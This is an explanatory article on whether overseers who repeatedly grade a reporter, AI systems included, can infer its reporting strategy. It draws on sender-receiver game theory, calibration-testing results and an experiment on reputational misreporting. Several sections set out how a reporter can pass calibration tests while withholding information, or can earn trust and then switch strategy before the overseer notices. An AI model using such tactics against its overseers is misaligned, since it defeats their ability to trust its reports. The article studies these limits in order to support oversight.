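# Can human overseers infer the reporting strategy of a system they repeatedly grade?

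## Reports, private information and reporting strategies

A reporting strategy is the rule by which a person or system with private information decides what to tell an audience that lacks it. For example, a used-car dealer knows which of his cars have bad gearboxes, a stock analyst has read accounts that her clients have not, and an AI system can have information, hidden from its user, about how it reached an answer. The audience reads a report, acts on it or grades it, and often learns the truth later. Economists have modelled such exchanges since the early 1980s, usually as "sender-receiver games". An audience that grades the same source many times could learn the rule behind its reports, but whether people do is an empirical question.

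The *reporter* has the information and the *evaluator* reads the report; economists mostly call them sender and receiver. An evaluator whose reporter is an AI system is an *overseer*. The reporter's *private information* is what she knows, and the evaluator does not, when she reports. It may be the whole truth (the dealer has driven the car) or only a clue (the analyst has a hunch about next year's profits). The *message* is what she sends, and silence counts as a message if she could have spoken. The *outcome* is what was in fact true, and the *grade* is the evaluator's verdict on the reporter, which may be a score, a fee or an opinion of her skill. *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) puts these events in a fixed order, in which the expert receives information and sends a message, and the evaluator then sees the outcome before he judges her, though real evaluators often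 have to grade without the outcome.

In a companion article, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, write the reporting strategy as a conditional probability:

P(message | private information)

A reporting strategy gives the probability of each message for each piece of information the reporter might have. An honest strategy puts probability 1 on the message that matches what the reporter knows. Other strategies mix, so the same information can lead to different messages. The evaluator never sees these probabilities directly, so everything he infers from a message depends on his conjecture about them.

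### A worked example of discounting

Suppose half of all products are good. The reporter knows the quality of each one. She always calls a good product good, and she calls a bad product good 40% of the time.

Out of 1,000 products, 500 are good and all of them get the message "good". Of the 500 bad ones, 200 get it too. So 700 products carry the label and 500 of those deserve it, which makes the chance that a product called good really is good 500/700, or 71%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure in general form. With a false rate of r and an even split of good and bad products,

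P(good | "good") = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5r) = 1 / (1 + r)

If the false rate rises to 80%, the reporter calls 400 bad products "good", and the chance that a product called "good" is actually good falls to 500/900, or 56%. The message "bad" remains fully reliable because this reporter never applies it to a good product.

*Discounting* means changing one's belief less than the report would require if taken at face value. Here the right discount is 29 percentage points in the first case and 44 in the second. A *credulous* evaluator treats every message as a truthful statement of what the reporter knows, so his belief rises to 100% in both cases. This error can cost a buyer money. If he wants at least a 60% chance of a good product, he should buy after a "good" report when the false rate is 40% and refuse when it is 80%, but a credulous buyer buys in both cases.

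### What evaluators should infer in theory

Game theorists explain a false rate with the idea of *equilibrium*, in which each side does the best it can given what the other side does, and the evaluator's conjecture about the reporting strategy is correct. Because equilibrium theory assumes that the evaluator already knows this strategy, it provides a standard for judging what people infer but doesn't explain how they could come to infer it. The standard varies a good deal with what the reporter wants and what she can say.

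**Cheap talk.** In a cheap-talk setting, the reporter can send any message, and her choice affects her only through what the evaluator does next. If she wants the same action whatever the truth, as a seller wants a sale, and the evaluator can only buy or not buy, her messages can't be informative. Wolitzky's MIT graduate lecture notes, *Lecture 4* (2024), list this among the cases where every equilibrium is uninformative. In the product example, if the word "good" secured a sale, the seller would use it for every bad product, the false rate would rise to 100%, and hearing the word would leave the buyer at the 50% he started from.

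When the reporter and the evaluator share some interests, reports can be partly informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the reporter then in effect reveals only which interval her information lies in. For an example that fits the formulas in Wolitzky's notes, suppose the ideal budget for a project is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser knows the ideal budget and wants the evaluator to overshoot it by 0.1. She cannot credibly name the figure, because he would expect her to inflate it. The most she can convey is whether it lies below or above 0.3. He picks 0.15 if she says "below" and 0.65 if she says "above". The cutoff is 0.3 because an adviser whose true figure is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both budgets, so she is indifferent between them. A smaller bias would permit more intervals. In this equilibrium,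 the evaluator is never fooled on average. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, find that puzzling because the theory can explain deliberate vagueness but not successful deception.

In **verifiable disclosure**, the reporter can stay silent but cannot lie. Suppose equal numbers of sellers have products worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each can prove what her product is worth. If all of them stayed silent, buyers would expect the average, 1.5, so the sellers with a 3 do better to disclose. The average among the silent sellers then falls to 1, so the sellers with a 2 disclose too. That lowers the average to 0.5, and the sellers with a 1 follow. Only the sellers with a 0 stay silent, so buyers should infer that a silent seller's product is worth 0. This is the "unraveling" argument, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018)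 credits to a 1981 paper by the economist Paul Milgrom.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, 2019) shows the gap between these predictions most clearly, because it puts both rules into one model. The reporter wants the evaluator to guess "red" whatever the truth, and the evaluator wants to guess correctly. When the reporter cannot commit to a reporting strategy in advance, the predicted correlation between the truth and the guess is 0 if she may lie, and 1 if she may stay silent but not lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these two settings as the ends of a continuum. A false rate of 40% plausibly falls between them, where lying is possible but something discourages it.

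**Reputational reporting.** Some reporters have no stake in the decision but want the evaluator to think them well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that even for these reporters, full honesty is not an equilibrium outside special cases.

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) presents a version of the problem simple enough to solve by hand. The truth is either blue or orange, and blue is more likely. Half of all reporters are informed, meaning that they receive a signal that always matches the truth. The other half receive a signal that is equally likely to be blue or orange, whatever the truth is. Nobody knows which kind of reporter she is. A reporter who sees blue must report blue, but one who sees orange may report either colour. The evaluator then learns the truth and estimates the chance that she was informed, and her pay rises with his estimate.

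If blue has an initial chance of 60% and the reporter sees an orange signal, orange becomes more likely, at two in three. If the evaluator trusts her, an accurate report earns a rating of 67% and an inaccurate one earns 0. She tells the truth because her expected rating is 44% if she reports orange and 22% if she switches to blue. If blue's initial chance is 80%, however, blue is still more likely after an orange signal, at 57%, and misreporting gives her a higher expected rating than honesty, 38% compared with 29%.

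The switch comes at 75%. Above that, the only equilibrium is for reporters to say "blue" every time, and an evaluator who understands this should keep his rating at 50% whether a "blue" report proves right or wrong. Below 75%, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is always saying "blue", because an evaluator who expects everyone to say "blue" will give a guaranteed 50% to anyone who does, which beats the 44% from an honest "orange". So the right inference can depend on which equilibrium a group of reporters has settled into, even when their incentives are identical.

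When experts have richer information, the same motive leads them, in Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples, to shade their predictions toward what everyone already expected. They fear that an extreme prediction will look like the product of a noisy signal. In the *Professional advice* model, no equilibrium has more than two distinct messages, so the expert can at best convey the direction of her information, not its strength.

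### Level-k reasoning and cursed beliefs

Few people solve for an equilibrium before reading a report. Two models of imperfect inference recur in the experimental literature, and each describes a different kind of error.

*Level-k* models assume that people start from a naive picture of how others behave, called level 0, and reason a few steps beyond it. Crawford and colleagues explain that in models of communication, level 0 is usually a truthful reporter and a credulous evaluator. A level-1 reporter does whatever works best against a credulous evaluator. In the convention Meloso and colleagues follow, a level-1 evaluator responds to a level-1 reporter, and so on. Crawford and colleagues put most people between one and three steps.

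In the product market, a level-1 seller calls every product good, so a level-1 evaluator ignores the label and still puts the chance that the product is good at 50%. Suppose that 60% of sellers are honest and 40% are at level 1. Sellers then label bad products good 40% of the time, and the correct estimate for a product labelled good is again 71%. The credulous evaluator's estimate is 100% and the level-1 evaluator's is 50%, and neither has used any outcomes to form it. A variant called the cognitive hierarchy model lets people respond to a mixture of lower levels, so an evaluator could reach 71% if he happened to assume the right mixture.

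Level-k is mainly a model of first encounters. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning (2025)* introduces it for situations where players have few or no precedents, and Crawford and colleagues accept that enough experience with similar games tends to move behaviour toward equilibrium. The model therefore describes where an evaluator is likely to begin, but is less informative about one who has already graded a hundred reports.

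*Cursed* beliefs are a different sort of mistake. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, describe people who correctly predict how often others take each action but underrate how far those actions depend on what the others know. A fully cursed evaluator in the product example knows that 70% of all products get called good. He thinks this happens to good and bad products alike, so the message tells him nothing. Eyster and Rabin measure the tendency with a number χ (chi) between 0 and 1, and in the product example their formula reduces to a weighted average:

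belief = (1 − χ) × correct belief + χ × belief before the message

The beliefs that a product is good then compare as follows.

| Evaluator | After "good", false rate 40% | After "good", false rate 80% | After "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (χ = 0) | 71% | 56% | 0% |
| Credulous | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Half cursed (χ = 0.5) | 61% | 53% | 25% |
| Fully cursed (χ = 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A cursed evaluator is thus too sceptical of good news. He is also too relaxed about bad news, and this second error is the one that tends to cost money. Eyster and Rabin give the example of a car offered at $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a sound car worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the owner of a lemon would sell at that price, but a buyer with χ above two thirds buys anyway. A cursed buyer also underreacts to silence. In the disclosure example,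 a buyer with χ = 0.8 values a silent seller's product at 1.2 even when only sellers of worthless products stay silent. The seller whose product is worth 1 then prefers to stay silent too, so the unraveling stops early.

Eyster and Rabin also sketch, without proving it, how fully cursed beliefs could survive experience. In their story, newcomers see a great many past actions but never the final payoffs, and they do not consider the others' incentives. This suggests that the kind of feedback matters as well as the amount. In a footnote, they add that in many environments people could far more plausibly learn how others behave than learn others' strategies.

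### Three things an evaluator might infer

The word "infer" covers at least three separate tasks, and a study that tests one of them may have little bearing on the others.

*Decoding* means learning how likely each outcome is, given each message. The evaluator in the product example can do this by counting how many of the 700 products called good were actually good, which is 500. He doesn't need to know why the other 200 were called good.

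*Rating competence* means judging how good the reporter's information is. The rating depends on what the evaluator assumes about her honesty, as well as on her hits and misses. In Meloso and colleagues' game, after an accurate "blue" report, the evaluator should give her a rating of 67% if he is sure that she reports truthfully, 57% if he thinks that she reports an orange signal truthfully half the time, and 50% if he thinks that she never reports one truthfully.

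*Recovering the strategy* means estimating the probabilities P(message | private information). An evaluator can succeed at one of the three tasks and fail at another, mainly because an outcome shows what was true, not what the reporter knew. Recovering the strategy is the most demanding of the three, and it is useful when conditions change. Suppose a reporter calls every good product good and also calls 40% of bad products good. When half of all products are good, a report of "good" is correct 71% of the time. If the share of good products falls to 10% and the reporter's strategy stays the same, that figure drops to 22%. An evaluator who knows the strategy and the new share can calculate this before seeing any outcomes, while one who has only memorised the 71% figure will be badly wrong.

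## What a record of graded reports can and cannot reveal

Even an evaluator who kept every message, learned every outcome and made no mistakes in reasoning could recover only part of a reporting strategy, because the record pairs messages with outcomes but does not include what the reporter knew.

### Two reporters with the same record

Take the product market again, with half of all products good. Reporter A checks each product with an instrument that is right 70% of the time, and she honestly passes on the reading. Reporter B knows the quality of every product and misstates it at random 30% of the time. Over 1,000 products, either of them will on average produce this record:

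| | Called "good" | Called "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good products | 350 | 150 |
| Bad products | 150 | 350 |

A longer record won't separate A from B, because both generate the same probabilities. The reason is visible in the formula for what the evaluator can estimate:

P(message | truth) = Σ P(message | private information) × P(private information | truth)

The sum runs over everything the reporter might have known. Its two factors are the reporting strategy and the quality of her information, and the record gives only the combined result. A reporter whose instrument is 80% accurate and who misstates one reading in six is also right 70% of the time, as is one with a 90% accurate instrument who misstates a quarter of her readings. The record does limit both factors, though. Nobody can be right 70% of the time on information that is less than 70% accurate, and a reporter who misstates good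 and bad readings equally often can't be misstating more than 30% of them.

None of this affects how to decode a report, because the chance of a good product after "good" is 70% with either reporter, so the right discount is 30 percentage points. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) has a similar, more general result for forecasts that are right on average within each group of cases where the user would take the same action. No policy has a better guaranteed payoff than acting on such forecasts at face value, whatever produced them.

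An evaluator who has only the 70% figure cannot predict how A and B will respond when conditions change. If the evaluator offers a large enough bonus for correct reports, B can go to 100% while A stays at 70%. A better instrument would help A but not B. If a manufacturer starts paying for favourable reports, A, who is honest, will carry on as before, but B may begin to call every bad product good.

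### What would tell them apart

The most direct remedy is to find out later what the reporter knew. If the evaluator can inspect A's instrument readings, they will always match her messages, whereas B's messages will contradict what B knew 30% of the time. Nine random audits of B would have only about a 4% chance of finding no mismatch.

Some theorists assume conditions that let the evaluator tell a lie from an honest mistake. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) models an adviser who always knows the truth and a decision-maker who sees it afterwards. If honesty is the agreed policy, one false message proves that the adviser departed from it. If the adviser might not have known the truth, the same message could be an honest mistake.

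The evaluator can also vary the incentives, for example by paying for accuracy in a random half of cases. B should report more accurately when the bonus applies, and A should not. This is weaker evidence than an audit because A might read her instrument more carefully for money, and B might forgo the bonus to keep looking like A.

An evaluator can also compare several reporters that have the same information. Two honest reporters who read the same instrument always agree, while two like B, who know the truth and misstate it independently, agree only 58% of the time. But honest reporters with separate instruments also agree 58% of the time, and dishonest reporters who coordinate can always agree. The evaluator therefore has to know that the reporters read the same instrument and did not coordinate.

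### How many reports it takes

Decoding is possible in principle, but it's slow. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a message is right 70% or 80% of the time. After ten uses, a 70% message has a 38% chance of having been right at least eight times. To tell a rate p from a higher rate q with the same risk of error in both directions, he needs roughly

n ≈ [z × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q))) / (q − p)]²

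graded uses of the message, where z is 1.28 for a 10% risk and 1.645 for a 5% risk. For 70% against 80%, this comes to about 120 uses at a 10% risk and 200 at a 5% risk. If the reporter uses the message in only one report out of ten, 200 uses take 2,000 reports. Comparing two reporters whose rates are both unknown takes about 400 uses from each.

Late outcomes add a fixed delay. If the reporter files one report a week and each outcome takes a year to arrive, the evaluator needs 252 weeks instead of 200 to collect 200 graded reports, which is less tolerable if the reporter changes during that time. If he learns the truth in only a random tenth of cases, he needs 2,000 reports to get 200 he can grade.

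Seeing outcomes only for accepted reports is a worse problem. A buyer who never buys after "bad" never learns how accurate that message is. He can also distort his record of "good". Suppose he has a clue of his own that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the reporter's, and he buys only if it also favours the product. Among the products he buys, a "good" message that is normally right 70% of the time will be right 90% of the time, and one that is normally right 80% of the time will be right 94% of the time. If he forgets that he bought selectively, he will think a 70% reporter is right 90% of the time. Even if he remembers, the gap he has to detect has shrunk from ten percentage points to four. He now needs about 530 purchases to detect it, which requires hearing "good" about 850 times.

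### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Many reporters state probabilities, and the usual check on them is calibration. It should rain on 30% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before her next forecast, must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. So if her probabilities are the true ones, she will pass this check in the long run. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, point out that she need not expect to be calibrated if she does not see the earlier outcomes.

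Dawid's theorem also covers any subset of days chosen using only what the forecaster knew beforehand. It fails if someone picks the days by their outcomes, since they could then choose only the dry ones. It also doesn't cover the reports the buyer selects using his clue, because the reporter never saw that clue.

A calibration test is fair to an honest expert, but less expert forecasters can pass it too. Dawid noted that a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while the other says 50% every day, yet both are perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, which is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for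 the second.

An expert can also pass a calibration test while holding information back. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) gives the example of a financial platform that knows each day whether the chance of a rising market is 5% or 95%. The platform earns more when users stay on the site to look for more information, so it prefers vaguer forecasts. On a 5% day it announces 15% eight times out of nine and 85% otherwise, and on a 95% day it does the reverse. The market then rises on exactly 15% of the "15%" days and 85% of the "85%" days. Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, a calibrated expert can blend her true probabilities in any such way but cannot exaggerate them, so forecasts of 0% and 100% would fail the test.

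This is the same problem as with reporters A and B, but with probabilities. A platform whose information supported only forecasts of 15% or 85%, and which reported them honestly, would have the same record. Both platforms would have a Brier score of about 0.13, so an evaluator could tell them apart only by knowing that the first could have scored 0.05.

The test can even favour the less honest of two equally informed forecasters. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster who faces a block of fair coin flips, then a block of certain zeros, then a block of certain ones. Suppose each block has 100 rounds and the coin comes up one 54 times. An honest forecaster has a four-point error on her "50%" forecasts. A dishonest one can remove the error by also saying "50%" on eight rounds that she knows will be zeros, so that 54 of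 her 108 "50%" forecasts come up one. Gokul and colleagues prove that no calibration measure for forecasts made in sequence can remove every incentive of this kind and still reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts. They also construct measures for which the possible gain becomes negligible as the record grows.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test whatever the weather does, if she may randomise her forecasts. Journals repeatedly rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", according to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022). Hart's own proof, which dates from 1995, goes as follows.

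1. Treat forecasting as a game of T days between the forecaster and a hostile "rainmaker", who chooses the weather and may randomise. Restrict her to N evenly spaced forecasts. She wants a small calibration error, meaning the average gap between what she forecast and how often it rained.
2. Suppose first that she knows the rainmaker's strategy. Each day she can work out the chance of rain and announce the nearest permitted forecast. Rounding costs her at most 1/(2N), and if T is at least N³, bad luck adds at most another 1/(2N) on average.
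3. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, she has a reply that keeps the expected error at or below 1/N.
4. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a finite game of this kind, a player who may randomise can guarantee in advance whatever she could secure by replying to a known opponent. There must therefore be a single randomised strategy that keeps the error this low against every rainmaker.

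With ten permitted forecasts, 1,000 days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most ten percentage points. Guaranteeing at most five points takes 8,000 days. The forecaster must randomize, because a rainmaker who could predict each forecast would send rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and sunshine otherwise, making every forecast wrong by at least 50 points.

Changing the test does not help much. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), describes a theorem that Sandroni published in 2003. If any test ends after a fixed number of periods and has at least, say, a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who states the true probabilities, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also pass it with at least a 95% chance. The proof follows the same lines as before. If she knew how the rainmaker chose the weather, she could announce his probabilities and pass. By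 a version of the minimax theorem, she therefore has a randomised strategy that passes against every rainmaker. Olszewski and Sandroni, and then Shmaya, extended the result to tests without a deadline, as long as the tester looks only at the outcomes and the forecasts actually made.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, require the expert to hand over a complete theory at the start, including what she would forecast after sequences of outcomes that never occur. They use this extra material to construct a test that no ignorant expert can be sure of passing. Requiring a complete theory resembles strategy feedback, in which the evaluator learns what a reporter would have said in other cases. The test's practical value is doubtful, since Foster and Vohra warn in their survey that tests of this type can take an extremely long time to fail an ignorant forecaster.

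Prior knowledge about the outcomes can also make an effective test possible. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) assumes that the order of outcomes carries no information, as with products drawn at random from one warehouse. Under that assumption, there is a test, using only the actual forecasts and outcomes, that an ignorant expert cannot count on passing. The impossibility results are therefore strongest when the tester knows least about what the expert is predicting. They also allow the ignorant expert unlimited computing power. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test that such an expert could pass only by factoring large numbers, which probably no efficient method can do.

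### Comparing forecasters and screening them

An evaluator usually has more than one source, and comparing two forecasters is easier than judging one alone. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple reputation test can identify her within a fixed time. The test amounts to a likelihood ratio. After each outcome, the evaluator divides the probability the first forecaster gave it by the probability the second gave it, then multiplies his odds that the first is the informed one by the result.

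If the informed forecaster correctly gives the probability as 80% or 20% each day while her rival always says 50%, an evaluator who starts at even odds will typically reach 20 to 1 in her favour after about 16 reports. Whatever the rival forecasts, the odds in his favour do not rise on average against someone who states the true probabilities, so the chance that they ever reach 20 to 1 is at most one in twenty.

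Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test (2008) checks each forecaster separately on the days when the others made a particular forecast. In the town where it rains every other day, the forecaster who always says 50% fails at once, because it always rains on the days when her rival says 100%. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) summarises what the test guarantees. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, whatever the others do, and when such an expert is present, a charlatan can pass only in a mathematically small set of worlds.

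Both methods depend on at least one forecaster knowing the truth about the process. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if nobody does, ignorant forecasters can pass such comparisons independently of one another. The methods also do not detect honesty. If reporters A and B each turn their labels into a 70% or 30% forecast, the likelihood ratio will favor neither, but both would fail cross-calibration. When A and B agree that a product is good and their errors are independent, the chance that it is good is 84%, not the 70% that each states. So A fails despite her honesty, because B's report contains information she did not have.

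Another approach is to give the reporter a reason to reveal what she knows. A simple contract pays an expert for her forecasts and fines her if they fail a test. Olszewski and Sandroni explain why this contract does not screen out ignorant experts when the test is manipulable. If the fee is 1, the fine is 10 and an ignorant expert can pass the test 95% of the time, she expects to gain 0.5 and accepts. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the pass-fail test with contracts whose payments depend directly on outcomes, so the evaluator learns from whether the expert accepts.

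*Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) asks how an employer should screen an election forecaster who wants only to be hired. The forecaster receives a series of private signals, which are more accurate if he is good, and reports after each one. If the employer could see the signals, she would reward consistency as well as accuracy, because a good forecaster's signals contradict each other less often. But she sees only his reports, and a bad forecaster can make those consistent too. Her best rule without randomisation is to pick one date in advance, ask for a prediction then, and hire him if it proves right. He has no reason to lie, because he is hired only if that prediction is correct.

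The date matters because, given enough time, bad forecasters also learn the answer. Suppose a good forecaster's signals are right 80% of the time, a bad one's are right 60% of the time, and the outcome reveals the truth. After one signal, the good forecaster is 20 points more likely to predict correctly. The gap peaks at 26 points after five signals (94% against 68%) and then narrows. If half of all candidates are good, a correct prediction after five signals raises the chance that the employer has found a good one from 50% to only 58%. The rule is hard to game, but it reveals little about any one forecaster. It also assumes that he has no stake in the outcome or in how anyone acts on his forecast, so it doesn't apply to most sellers.

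### When the reporter adapts to the discount

The analysis so far assumes that the reporting strategy stays fixed while the evaluator studies it. A reporter who responds to the evaluator may undo his work, but the argument that she will do so requires four premises.

1. The evaluator bases his discount on the reporter's past record.
2. The reporter knows or can guess this discount, and she cares what he does with her reports.
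3. The strategy that serves her best depends on his discount.
4. She changes her strategy faster than he notices the change.

His discount therefore fits a strategy that she has already abandoned. In the product market, suppose the seller keeps her false rate at 40% for the first 1,000 products, so the buyer learns to buy, and then raises it to 80%. The label's reliability drops from 71% to 56%, below the 60% he needs. But his running average still includes the old reports, and it takes another 2,000 products to fall to 60%. By then he has bought 1,800 products that he would have refused had he known her new strategy.

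Jain and Perchet prove that such a reversal can benefit the expert even when her information never changes. In their example, the chance of a given event is either 20% or 80% each day. For the first half of the game, the expert says "low" on 20% days and "high" on 80% days, and for the second half she swaps the words. After hearing a word, the evaluator picks the action that has done best so far on days with that word. Soon after the swap, his averages have shifted just enough that he picks actions that suit her and not him. Her average payoff is 28/11, or about 2.55, compared with the 2 she could get under a calibration test. His is about 5, which he could have got by ignoring her from the start.

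The evaluator in this example has the information he needs in his record but misses the swap because he gives the first day as much weight as the latest. By the formula above, about five uses of a word are enough to tell 20% from 80%. The buyer could likewise have detected the fall from 71% to 56% with about 100 recent reports of "good". But if he used only those 100 reports, he couldn't reliably tell 70% from 80%.

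The second premise does not hold for some reporters, who may be honest, follow a habit, serve too many evaluators to care about one, or never learn how much the evaluator discounts their reports. Even a reporter who does respond to the evaluator can settle into a stable strategy. In Jain and Perchet's main model, the evaluator follows the forecasts only while they pass a calibration test, and the expert loses a lot by failing it. The expert can then do no better than apply one fixed rule forever. Kivinen and Kuzmics likewise find lasting arrangements in which an adviser inflates her reports and the decision-maker knows this but acts as though he believed her. In both cases the reporter is strategic, but her record still reliably shows what her messages mean.

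Slow adaptation is mostly harmless too. If the seller's false rate rises by one point every 100 products, a buyer who averages the last 100 "good" labels is out of date by less than a point. Very fast switching does less damage than one might expect, because a seller who alternates between false rates of 40% and 80% every few products effectively has a false rate of 60%, and the buyer's long-run figure of 62.5% is correct on average.

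The argument from adaptation is therefore strongest when a reporter stays reliable long enough to earn trust, then changes before the evaluator's recent record reflects it. It is also strong when the reporter lies selectively. A seller who is honest about cheap products and lies about expensive ones can keep a respectable average indefinitely, though a buyer who sorted his record by price would notice the pattern.

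## When evaluators take accuracy for honesty

In the experiment closest to this question, published by Meloso and colleagues in *Management Science* in 2023, people played the blue-and-orange game described earlier, in which a reporter wants to look well informed and an evaluator rates her after seeing the truth. After every rating, the evaluator also learned whether the reporter had been informed, which is better feedback than most evaluators get in real life. Even so, evaluators rated reporters as if they were more honest in the condition where reporters were less honest.

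### The nested balls

The game uses balls with a coloured core inside an opaque shell. The core's colour is the truth, and the shell's colour is a signal that only the reporter sees. In each round, a computer chooses one of two urns with equal probability and draws one of its ten balls. In the informative urn, every shell matches its core. In the uninformative urn, half the cores of each colour have a shell of the other colour, so the shell's colour is no guide to the core's. Whether the reporter is informed therefore depends on chance and can change from round to round.

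The experimenters varied the *prior*, the chance of a blue core before anyone has seen anything. At a 60% prior, both urns hold six blue cores and four orange ones; at 80%, eight and two. Shells in the informative urn are split the same way, but the uninformative urn always has five shells of each colour.

Before she sees the shell, the reporter commits to either a truthful plan, in which she reports the shell's colour, or a misreporting plan, in which she reports blue whatever she sees. Neither plan lets her report orange after a blue shell, so an orange report is always honest. The evaluator sees the report and the core, then states the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earns one cent for each percentage point of this rating and pays a flat fee of 25 cents a round.

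The evaluator can win 75 cents. If he states a probability P that the ball came from the informative urn, he wins with probability 1 − (1 − P)² when it did and 1 − P² when it did not. He does best by stating what he believes. If the correct probability is p, stating P instead lowers his chance of winning by (P − p)².

The main treatment had 94 participants, half of them reporters and half evaluators, who kept their roles for 64 rounds. The prior alternated between four blocks of 16 rounds, so everyone played two blocks at each prior. The computer randomly re-paired reporters and evaluators every round and kept them anonymous. Evaluators learned which urn the ball had come from and could review their past rounds and take notes, but they never saw the shell or the reporter's plan. Unless otherwise noted, the results below come from the second block at each prior, when participants had some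 experience.

### The correct rating

Let f be the share of reporters who, in the evaluator's opinion, use the truthful plan. Suppose he gets a blue report and sees a blue core. If the ball came from the informative urn, its shell was blue, so the report was certain to be blue. If it came from the uninformative urn, the shell was blue half the time. The other half of the time it was orange, and the report was blue only if the reporter was misreporting, which has probability 1 − f. Since the two urns are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

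P(informed | "blue", blue core) = 1 / [1 + ½ + ½(1 − f)] = 2 / (4 − f)

Now suppose the core is orange. A ball from the informative urn must then have had an orange shell, so only a misreporter would have called it blue. The uninformative urn produces a blue report as often as before. The correct rating is therefore

P(informed | "blue", orange core) = (1 − f) / [(1 − f) + ½ + ½(1 − f)] = 2(1 − f) / (4 − 3f)

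Both formulas give 50% if nobody is truthful, and they give 67% and 0% respectively if everybody is. After an orange report, the correct ratings are always 67% for a matching core and 0% for a mismatch, whatever he believes about reporters.

The prior appears in neither formula, because the evaluator has already seen the core. It should therefore affect his ratings only by changing his belief about f. If reporters are less truthful at the 80% prior than at the 60% prior and he has learned this, a blue report's accuracy should affect his rating less at 80%. Comparing ratings at the two priors therefore tests whether evaluators learn the reporting strategy.

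### Why predictable outcomes invite misreporting

An orange shell is bad for a reporter's reputation because it lowers the chance that she is informed. When the prior probability of a blue core is 60%, the informative urn has four orange shells and the uninformative one has five, so a reporter who sees orange has a 44% chance of being informed. At the 80% prior, the informative urn has only two orange shells, and her chance drops to 29%. She can hide the orange shell by reporting blue, and the more likely the core is to be blue, the less likely it is to contradict her report.

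The accuracy of each plan also shows the incentive. A truthful reporter is right 75% of the time at either prior, because her shell always matches the core when she is informed and half the time when she is not. A reporter who always says blue is right 60% of the time at one prior and 80% at the other. A credulous evaluator rewards only accuracy, so the reporter switches to misreporting at a prior of 75%. A more suspicious evaluator makes honesty harder to sustain. At the 60% prior, honesty benefits the reporter only if the evaluator believes that more than four in seven reporters are truthful.

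Meloso and colleagues found that reporters moved in the predicted direction, but not by much. They chose the truthful plan 49% of the time at the 60% prior and 37% at the 80% prior. About 41% of reporters mostly misreported at both priors, 30% were mostly truthful at both, and only 15% switched from mostly truthful to mostly misreporting as the outcome became more predictable. The usual form of level-k reasoning for communication games predicts that every reporter will be honest at the 60% prior, so it fits the results there poorly.

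### What evaluators did

An evaluator who knew these truthful shares could use the two formulas to work out what ratings to give. The table compares those ratings with the average ratings evaluators actually gave.

| Report and core | Average, 60% prior | Correct, 60% prior | Average, 80% prior | Correct, 80% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue", blue core | 54% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| "Blue", orange core | 35% | 40% | 30% | 44% |
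| "Orange", orange core | 59% | 67% | 59% | 67% |
| "Orange", blue core | 15% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

Evaluators rated reporters in a sensible order, highest after a correct orange report, lowest after a wrong orange report, and in between after a blue report. The average ratings after orange reports are too close to 50%, but the medians are almost exactly right, at 65% or 66% for a correct report and 1% for a wrong one.

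The evaluators made their large error on wrong blue reports at the 80% prior, giving them 30% when the correct figure was 44%. At that prior, most such reports come from people who saw an orange shell and hid it, and many of those people were informed. The evaluators treated the reports more like honest mistakes by someone with a useless signal.

Evaluators also adjusted their ratings in the wrong direction when the prior changed. The gap between their ratings of correct and incorrect blue reports should have shrunk from 17 points at the 60% prior to 11 at the 80% prior, but it grew from 19 to 26. Meloso and colleagues estimated the share of truthful reporters, f, that best fitted each evaluator's ratings of blue reports. The median evaluator rated as if this share rose from 50% at the 60% prior to 65% at the 80% prior, when it actually fell from 49% to 37%. At the 60% prior, a quarter of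 evaluators rated as if nobody was truthful, and another quarter as if at least 80% of reporters were.

Experience did little to improve the evaluators' ratings. Meloso and colleagues report medians for each block in the 2019 version of the paper. At the 80% prior, 37% of wrong blue reports in the first block came from the informative urn, and the median rating was 36%. In the second block, that share rose to 46% as reporters misreported more, but the median rating fell to 30%, a drop small enough to be chance. At the 60% prior, the median rose from 30% to 40% while the true frequency stayed at 37%. So the ratings differed between priors in the correct direction at first, and the reversal appeared only in the later blocks.

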